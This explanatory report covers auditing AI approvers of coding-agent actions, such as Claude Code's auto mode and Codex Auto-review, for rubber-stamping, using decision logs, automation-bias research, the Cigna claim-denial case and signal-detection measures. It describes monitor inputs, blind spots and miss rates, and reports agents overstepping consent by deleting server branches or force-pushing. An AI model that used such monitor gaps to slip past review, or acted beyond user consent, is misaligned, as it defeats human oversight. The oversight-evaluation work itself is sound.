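# Auditing automated approval systems for rubber-stamping from their decision logs

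## What is an automated approver, and what does its log record?

An automated approver is a program that decides whether another program's proposed action may go ahead. Most current approvers are AI language models, and the best-documented ones review the actions of coding agents, which are AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on a user's machine. Previously, the agent would stop, show the proposed command to a person, and wait for that person to approve it.

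Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeatedly clicking to approve requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In spring 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI both handed the approvals to a second model. But a model can also approve everything without judging it, and can then look much like one that has examined everything and found it harmless. Reflexive approval, or rubber-stamping, means approving requests regardless of their content. Detecting it has to start from the decision trace, which is everything logged about one approval decision: the request, the verdict, the time, the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), any stated confidence, any reasoning text and any later reversal.

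### One request, from proposal to verdict

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. In one case, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base, and they can be stored on the user's machine or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

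Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which a model approves actions, and Anthropic uses this case to show how it works. Claude Code first checks the command against fixed rules. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does editing files inside the project, where version control can undo a mistake. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes to the approver, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In its first pass, the classifier is instructed to lean towards blocking and outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. A "yes" triggers a second pass over the same material, this time with written reasoning. The second pass also blocks the deletion, because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

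The agent then receives the denial and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. It can also ask the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the user's reply can lift the block if it names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, but a general "go ahead and delete" would not be enough.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The programmer Willison noted the launch of Claude Code's auto mode on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Its classifier checks actions in two passes to save money. The first is a one-token check that most actions clear, so the classifier reasons only about the ones flagged. The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

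Claude Code gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands themselves), but removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. It removed the tool output because hostile instructions from a web page could enter there. Without this material, the classifier cannot trace where information came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. When Anthropic tested other inputs, adding the prose and tool output made performance worse on its test set of overeager actions. Showing only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but the classifier then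 blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The rules applied before the classifier determine its coverage, which is the share of consequential actions that reach the classifier. Auto mode suspends any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for Python commands. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that they can still allow a destructive argument that the rule's author did not anticipate.

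Auto mode has changed enough since its launch that a log from April and one from November in effect record two different approvers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions and, before commands that could discard unsaved work, the state of the repository. In many kinds of session, however, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the main model's requests, and an auditor should not assume that the input is the same there. A "hard deny" tier, which covers sending private data outside, now blocks actions even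 when the user permits them. Most denials now give the name of a rule where they might once have given an explanation.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and needs approval only to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* how a separate Codex agent grades each request for approval against the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. They wanted a separate agent because training pushes the main one to finish its task, which pressures it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

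In their illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer's log would therefore cover about 7% of the agent's actions, though presumably a much larger share of the risky ones. Harm done inside the sandbox would not appear in the log.

OpenAI's approver sees more than Claude Code's. *Auto-review* lists its inputs as user messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, leaving out only the agent's private reasoning. The approver therefore sees the agent's account of what it is doing, which Anthropic chose to keep from Claude Code's approver. It can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. Under the decision rule in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy allows, high-risk actions also need enough authorization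 from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run.

OpenAI has also kept changing its approver. At launch, the approver used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. According to a footnote in Anthropic's August announcement, a new version of Auto-review had come out the week before. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists further changes to the reviewer, under its internal name "Guardian", on 18 November. One entry reads "Reuse Guardian reviewer history for direct reviews". If this means one review carries over into the next, an auditor cannot treat consecutive verdicts as independent samples.

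### The fields of a decision trace

Neither product exports its logs until someone turns on telemetry. The export then includes some fields by default and others only with an extra setting. An operator has to build the remaining fields.

| Field | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Free | Free |
| Who decided | Free in recent versions | Free |
| Request | Tool name free; command text needs a setting | In local review transcripts, kept by default |
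| Time | Timestamp free; length of the wait needs optional tracing | In OpenAI's own review analytics |
| Tokens | No separate count when the server does the review | In OpenAI's own review analytics |
| Confidence | Must be built | Must be built; risk and authorization ratings come closest |
| Reasoning | Rule name for many blocks; the rest must be built | A rationale goes back to the agent |
| Override | An auditor must piece it together | An auditor must piece it together |

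Anthropic's Claude Code logs the same source label, "config", whether a fixed rule or the classifier made the decision. An auditor needs a newer field, which records the classifier's own verdict, to tell the two apart. OpenAI's Codex has made this distinction since March 2026, when *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) gave automated approvals their own label.

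The classifier's verdict can be "allow", "block", "no_verdict" or "unavailable". Anthropic also uses these four values for its desktop agent Cowork. "No_verdict" and "unavailable" are denials made without a judgment because the check failed. A check that breaks off partway can also be recorded as "block", so a partial outage may look like an approver that has become stricter.

A copy of OpenAI's code history at git.halfakop.ru (2026) describes a review event that records the decision, the reason for any failure, the risk assessment, the token use and the timing. OpenAI left out commands, file paths and the reviewer's rationale to limit the personal information it collects. That is sensible, but it prevents anyone from using the log to test for rubber-stamping, because the test is whether verdicts depend on the content of the requests.

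Under auto mode's launch design, most approvals come from the first check, which outputs only one token, so there is no reasoning text to save. An operator looking for doubts behind approvals would start with actions that the first check flagged and the second allowed, since the same approver gave two different answers. Most of these actions will be harmless, because the first check is designed to overreact. However, Anthropic's list of fields for a permission decision doesn't include the first check's answer.

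Companies already read these logs for a different purpose. OpenAI (2026) describes an AI triage agent that runs whenever a security alert flags unusual behavior by the coding agent Codex. The triage agent reads the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions to work out what Codex was doing. An audit for rubber-stamping uses the same records to examine the approver.

### Three failures and how to count them

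An audit looks for three kinds of failure. In reflexive approval, the approver allows any request, whether it is a test run or the deletion of a production database. In a hidden conflict, the approver allows a request even though its other signals favor denial. For example, it may write in its reasoning that the user never mentioned the server's branches and still allow their deletion. In degraded oversight, the approval system stops a smaller share of unsafe requests over time, for example nine in ten in March and six in ten in September.

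Real cases can be hard to sort. When Anthropic examined actions that its classifier had wrongly allowed, it found that in most of them the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The reasoning behind such a verdict could contain many warnings and still be consistent, but wrong about what the user had authorized.

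Three rates measure how well an approver does:

- The catch rate is the number of unsafe requests it denies, divided by all the unsafe requests it receives.
- The miss rate is the remainder, the share of unsafe requests it lets through. Anthropic calls this the false-negative rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of safe requests it denies, divided by all the safe requests it receives. Anthropic calls this the false-positive rate.

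Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. It denies 8 of the 10 unsafe requests and 20 of the 990 safe ones. Its catch rate is 80%, its miss rate 20% and its false-alarm rate about 2%. Now suppose 4 more unsafe actions ran under an allow rule and never reached the approver. The system as a whole stopped 8 of 14 unsafe actions, or 57%. Oversight can therefore get worse as users add allow rules, even if the approver performs as well as before.

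None of these rates can be calculated from the log alone. The log records which requests the approver denied but not which were actually unsafe, so someone has to supply that information from another source.

### Two meanings of "override"

In an audit of approvers, an override is a later decision by someone with authority that reverses the approver's verdict, and it may be a sign that a person was paying attention. Research on hospital alerts uses the word differently. There, a doctor overrides a computer's warning about a prescription, such as a warning that two drugs interact, by dismissing it and prescribing anyway, and may do so reflexively.

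Both senses of "override" apply when a user overrides a denial, which both coding products allow. In Claude Code the user marks the blocked action for a retry. In Codex the command "/approve" allows one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer examines again and can still refuse. A user who does this is dismissing a warning, like the doctor, and may be doing so out of habit. The override that would best reveal a rubber stamp is the opposite one, in which a person decides that an approved action should never have run. By then the action has usually happened, so the user can't block it. The evidence is in incident reports and reverted changes, and an operator who wants it in the decision trace has to link it to the original approval. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the signals they monitor in production, and an auditor given such a figure should ask whether it counts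 overrides of denials or of approvals.

### Haste in people and in models

A person who approves a command in half a second may be tired, bored, used to harmless prompts or familiar with the command. A model's response time depends on other things, such as its design, the server load and the reasoning setting. Auto mode's first check, for example, is fast because it produces one token.

Human and automated approvers also seem to change differently over a session. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. A model can still get worse within a session if it loses information. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so an early instruction such as "don't push" holds only while it remains in the conversation. When Claude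 Code condenses a long conversation to save space, the instruction can disappear, and pushes that the classifier would have blocked earlier may go through. In a log, that could look a lot like a reviewer getting tired. Fewer prompts might help a tired person, but Anthropic's remedy for the lost instruction is a fixed deny rule.

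## What do the logs of human reviewers show about reflexive approval?

Researchers studied people who accept a machine's output without checking it long before AI models approved anything. They call this tendency automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Some studies of careless reviewing use logs much like an automated approver's decision trace, so they give some idea of which records show that a reviewer has stopped judging.

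### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a deletion because the coding agent proposed it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as accepting faulty code because the automated tests passed.

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias. In experiments on flying and monitoring tasks, people with an automated aid missed problems it didn't flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and people skipped checks most when they had a lot else to think about. *Dependable AI-Assisted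 Engineering* (2026) summarizes the same review as finding that both experts and novices made these errors and that training alone did not prevent them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice.

Recent experiments still find the effect, though its size depends on the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates in view. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate, and put the rate at about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make these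 switches more common, but it made the errors larger. The experts also relied on the AI more when they felt more confident while using it, so confidence was not a sign of independent checking.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Denying a permission prompt also takes extra work, because the reviewer usually has to figure out what the agent should do instead, while approving takes one click.

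Rosbach and colleagues could measure automation bias directly because they knew each expert's judgment before the expert saw the AI's answer. Approval logs seldom contain this initial judgment, so an auditor who has only the log must look for indirect signs, such as speed and repetition.

### The hospital alert study

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for such signs in the records of a Singapore hospital campus. In March 2017 the hospital introduced an alert for patients whose urinary catheter had been in for a long time, which puts them at risk of infection. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, which then came back the next time.

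An auditor of approvals wants to detect clicks that no longer depend on what is on the screen. This may happen when a doctor dismisses a machine's warning, and also when a person with automation bias follows a machine's advice.

By December 2018 the log held 66,049 alerts, covering 1,152 physicians and 1,874 patients. The physicians dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under 3 seconds and about 13% in under 1 second, which Wang and colleagues thought too short to assess the content. The mean time per alert fell from 5.90 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.43 seconds at the 60th. Interns and senior specialists took similar times to dismiss alerts.

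Wang and colleagues also wanted a number for how strong each physician's habit had become by a given moment. They used a simple learning rule:

H(t+1) = H(t) + a(x(t) − H(t))

Here H(t) is the strength of the habit when alert number t appears, and x(t) is 1 if the physician dismisses that alert and 0 if they act on it. The learning rate, a, sets how far each response moves H. Every physician starts with H at 0, because nobody had seen this alert before March 2017.

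With a = 0.05, the middle of the three rates that Wang and colleagues tried, the first dismissal moves H from 0 to 0.05. The second adds 5% of the remaining 0.95, bringing H to 0.0975. After n dismissals in a row, H equals 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so it is about 0.64 after 20 dismissals and about 0.95 after 60. If the physician dismisses 20 alerts and acts on the next one, H drops from 0.64 to 0.61, and two more dismissals bring it back above 0.64.

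H depends heavily on the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues chose rather than measured. After 60 straight dismissals, H is 0.45 at a rate of 0.01 and almost 1 at a rate of 0.1. The main result still held at all three rates. When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the physician would dismiss the current alert were 64% to 81% higher, and the odds of a dismissal in under a second were 36% to 51% higher.

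H, the measure of habit strength, is a running average of a physician's past responses, with recent ones weighted most. A physician who dismissed 20 alerts for good reasons would have the same H as one who dismissed 20 without reading them. Physicians may well have had good reasons, since they received about eight alerts per patient on average, and someone who had settled the matter at the first alert might sensibly dismiss the rest. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of alerts per patient, but they claim only an association between habit and dismissal. They studied a single type of alert and did not measure which dismissals were mistakes.

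Part of the drop in response time may come from a change in who was in the sample, because only physicians who had received 60 alerts could contribute to the later average. When Wang and colleagues compared physicians with their own earlier behavior, response time still fell as H rose, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Stable differences between physicians also accounted for about 72% of the otherwise unexplained variation in whether they dismissed an alert, but only about 16% of the variation in how long they took. If human approvers are similar, an auditor who flags everyone above a fixed approval rate will mostly flag people who usually approve a lot. A change from a reviewer's own earlier record would be more informative.

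### One dangerous command among the routine ones

In the Singapore log, nobody could tell a careless dismissal from a sensible one. Anthropic avoided that problem by using a planted case, a request with a known right answer, in its study of 1,053 paid testers, which also produced the figures on how vigilance falls over a session. The company presented it to the testers as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

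The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode let through, they would have stopped only six more, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

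The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% late in one, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The drop could reflect fatigue or the habit that Wang and colleagues describe. It could also be that the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts were working faster, or caring less, from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. People protecting their own projects might do better. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment either, and an approver can reach a high catch rate by blocking many commands, including harmless ones.

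In Anthropic's usage data, people doing real work reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are unsafe.

The figure for plans shows that users are willing to refuse Claude Code something. However, people reject plans for reasons other than danger, for example because a plan is safe but solves the wrong problem. Once users have accepted a plan, they may have little reason to object to the commands that carry it out. The gap between 3% and 39% is therefore consistent with reflexive approval, but it does not measure how common reflexive approval is.

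Anthropic also looked at harm in real sessions by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These sessions had real stakes, unlike the experiment, but Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and in how careful they were.

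According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Actions that then run without a prompt leave no human decision to audit.

### What real checking looked like in "Looks Fine to Me"

The experiment with paid testers could show that people missed dangerous commands, but not what they were doing at the time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 reviewers as each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing, while software logged their typing, cursor movements, messages and test runs.

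The agent wrote correct code in two of the six tasks, made an error that the supplied checks exposed in another two, and made a "silent" error that the checks missed in the remaining two. Dissanayake and colleagues had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors with usable results.

The recorded signals differed widely in how well they separated the errors that people fixed from the ones they missed:

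| Signal | Did it separate fixed from missed errors? |
|---|---|
| Time on the task | Yes: 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8 |
| Share of time without typing | Yes: 62.2% against 42.5% |
| Self-rated thoroughness | Yes, mainly in comparison with the person's own usual rating |
| Self-rated confidence | No: 79% of misses came with a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Typing rate, deletions, cursor movement | No |
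| Gaze | Not reliably |
| Heart and breathing measures | No |

A promising signal in gaze data can be misleading. Across all participants, those who fixed an error rested their eyes on fewer points per minute than those who missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rested their eyes on more points per minute when they fixed the error. The first result probably had more to do with differences between people than with how carefully they were checking.

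Time on the task is also an imperfect measure of checking, because someone who finds an error then has to correct it and test the correction. Some of the extra five minutes may have gone to that work rather than to checking. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that pauses in typing may be time spent reading and reasoning, which seems plausible, although a person waiting for the agent would not be typing either.

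An auditor would have learned very little from counting checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases, however, their checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases they tested something that could go wrong given the task's requirements, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the error. Participants recognized the error in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors in other ways.

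One task, for example, asked for a program that totals a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Both tests might look the same in a log that records only "ran code". Dissanayake and colleagues had to read the messages and test code by hand, knowing where the error was, to tell them apart.

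Participants also got better at fixing silent errors without checking more often. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while the share of cases with at least one additional check stayed at about 92%. An auditor who tracked only activity would have missed the improvement, and could presumably miss a decline too.

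Noticing a failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and each took minutes rather than the seconds people usually spend on a permission prompt.

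Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose but do not test several warning signs that an organization could look for in its own logs. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or it may not rise when the agent's actions become more complex. Reviewers may disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The last sign fits best with *Looks Fine to Me*, where looking for the right evidence mattered more than being active.

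They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure stops being reliable once people are judged by it (Goodhart's law). A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait a few seconds before clicking.

### The Cigna case

Timing records have served as evidence of rubber-stamping in a dispute over the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Although these decisions were denials of payment rather than approvals, the doctors were likewise accused of signing off on a computer's output without judging it.

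Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it. Former employees told ProPublica that mismatched claims went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

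Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. In court the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

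Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) lists the 1.2 seconds as the plaintiffs' allegation and makes no finding about it. The judge dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits but let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. The judge based that part of the ruling on the wording of the health plans, which required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge wrote that Cigna could not meet this requirement by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

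A simpler record, the denial letter, was decisive for three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the court concluded that PxDx had never reviewed their claims. An auditor of AI approvers similarly has to establish whether a fixed rule or the model made a decision when the log does not make this clear.

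The court had not ruled on the merits of the case by August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of patients by 29 October 2026. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

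If the 1.2-second average is accurate, the doctors cannot have read most of the files at any length. Over 300,000 claims, that average comes to 100 hours of doctors' time, enough to spend a full minute on at most 2% of the claims.

But an average over batches does not show how the doctors divided their time among claims. If they signed 99% of the claims at the former employee's pace of 50 in 10 seconds, or a fifth of a second each, they could have spent about 100 seconds on each of the remaining 3,000 and still averaged 1.2 seconds. Those 3,000 claims would have had a short review and the rest none, and nobody could use the average to identify the reviewed claims.

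The average also cannot show whether the denials were correct. A list of accepted diagnoses might be right in most cases even if no doctor looks at the individual claim. In one case ProPublica followed, an outside reviewer decided that a $350 vitamin D test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of reversals would be weak evidence that the other denials were correct. To test whether doctors were judging claims, an auditor would need the time spent on each claim and a record of whether anyone opened its file.

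## Does a very high approval rate mean that nobody is checking?

The approval rate is the easiest figure to get from a log, and for AI approvers it is usually very high. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 (99.0%) and denied 7. A person with the same record would probably be asked whether they were reading the requests.

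Very different approvers could have produced these numbers. Suppose 8 of the 720 requests were unsafe. A careful approver could have denied 7 of them, missed one, and approved every safe request. An approver that denied 7 requests at random would have the same totals but would most likely have let all 8 unsafe ones run. The snapshot shows that the reviewer caught at most 7 unsafe actions, but it puts no useful limit on how many the reviewer missed. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. This doesn't establish that the denied actions were unsafe, because a harmless action can have a safer alternative too.

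Trębacz and colleagues use the approval rate to measure convenience and test safety separately, on synthetic dangerous cases. In a sample of internal traffic from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This sample leaves out the requests that users refused, so it probably contains few unsafe ones, and even a strict approver would approve most of it.

### How the base rate drives the approval rate

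The approval rate depends on the base rate p, the false-alarm rate F and the catch rate H (for "hits", the usual word for correct detections in psychology):

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)

The first product is the share of requests that are safe and approved, and the second is the share that are unsafe and approved.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, so p is 0.1%, and the approver denies 0.4% of safe requests. If it catches 83% of the unsafe ones, it approves 0.999 × 0.996 + 0.001 × 0.17, or 99.52% of all requests. If it catches none of them, it approves 99.60%. An auditor comparing two such approvers by approval rate alone would need roughly 100,000 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The task gets easier as unsafe requests become more common:

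| Base rate | Approval rate if H is 83% | Approval rate if H is 0% | Decisions needed from each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.52% | 99.60% | About 100,000 |
| 1% | 98.77% | 99.60% | About 1,800 |
| 10% | 91.34% | 99.64% | About 95 |

Real logs are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because it assumes that both approvers have the same false-alarm rate. An approver that denied 0.48% of all requests at random would also approve 99.52%, and no number of decisions would distinguish it from the good approver by approval rate.

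The rate also depends on whether the auditor counts requests or sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included an auto mode denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But a classifier that approved about 99.5% of requests could produce the same figure. If it denied 0.48% of requests, independently of one another, a session with 22 reviewed requests would have a 10% chance of containing a denial. A false alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself put a denial in about 8% of such sessions, so the 10% figure is weak evidence that the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

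### Sensitivity and criterion

An approver may catch more unsafe requests because it has become better at recognizing them, or because it now denies more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two explanations. In the simple version that *Beyond detection rate* sets out, each decision rests on a single scale of evidence, which for an approver would be evidence of danger. Unsafe requests tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores overlap. The approver sets a cutoff, called the criterion, and denies any request that scores above it.

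If the scores of safe and unsafe requests both follow bell curves of the same width, two formulas describe the approver. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives them in this form:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 when the approver denies the same share of safe requests as of unsafe ones, as a pure rubber stamp would. The criterion, c, is 0 when the cutoff lies midway between the peaks. A positive c means the approver needs more evidence before it denies a request, so it is biased towards approval.

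The criterion can move without any change in sensitivity. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust their criterion to the payoffs for hits and false alarms, and a company that wants fewer interruptions has a reason to raise it. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* found such a shift in people who checked whether two photographs showed the same person. They were more inclined to answer "match" when they saw the face recognition system's final verdict than when they saw its similarity score. Their d' was about the same in both cases, but they were less accurate on the pairs that did not match when they saw the verdict. An auditor who looked only at their approval rate might have concluded that they had become worse at telling faces apart.

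### What auto mode's second check changed

In March 2026, Anthropic published enough figures to calculate both measures for auto mode's classifier. The classifier blocks an action only if its quick first check and its reasoned second check both flag it.

| | Catch rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Both checks | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.85 |

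The first check's criterion is close to neutral, even though Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. When unsafe actions are rare, a neutral criterion produces many false alarms. If 0.1% of actions were unsafe, only about 1 in 90 of the actions flagged by the first check would be unsafe. After the second check, about 1 in 6 of the blocked actions would be unsafe.

The second check reviews only flagged actions, so it can change a block to an approval but not an approval to a block, which raises the criterion. If that had been its only effect, d' would have stayed at 2.9, and cutting false alarms to 0.4% would have lowered the catch rate to about 59%. The catch rate fell only to 83%, so the written reasoning also seems to have made the classifier better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

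The same figures suggest that an auditor should look for mistakes among the actions that the first check flagged and the second allowed, if the auditor can identify them. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 1 in 800 of these approvals would be unsafe, more than seven times the rate of about 1 in 6,000 for all approvals. Nearly all of them would still be harmless.

All of these calculations combine rates from different datasets. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The catch rate comes from 52 real overeager actions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, so d' could be from about 3.2 to 4.0. The first check's miss rate of 6.6%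 doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, the full pipeline missed only 5.7%, which gives a d' of 4.2 at the same false-alarm rate. Sensitivity therefore depends on the set of requests as well as the approver, and an auditor can't assume that a d' measured on one set applies to another.

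Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which an attacker uses text to try to take over the agent. The 99.3% covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers thought many of the missed cases were not very serious. If every request in their user-approved sample was safe, the reviewer's false-alarm rate was about 0.9%, and its d' for overeager actions was about 3.7. That is close to auto mode's 3.6, but the two companies used different test cases, so these figures can't be used to rank the products.

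If an approver never denies anything, d' can't be calculated, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to each count of denials and one case to each total. With 52 unsafe requests and 10,000 safe ones, an approver that denied nothing would get a corrected H of 0.94%, a corrected F of 0.005%, and a d' of about 1.5. It would wrongly seem to have some ability to recognize danger. An auditor who finds no denials should report the raw counts.

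### The same approver on harder requests

Auto mode performs much worse on ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts for system administration tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 never reached the classifier, mostly or entirely because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without review. Of the 160 that did, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

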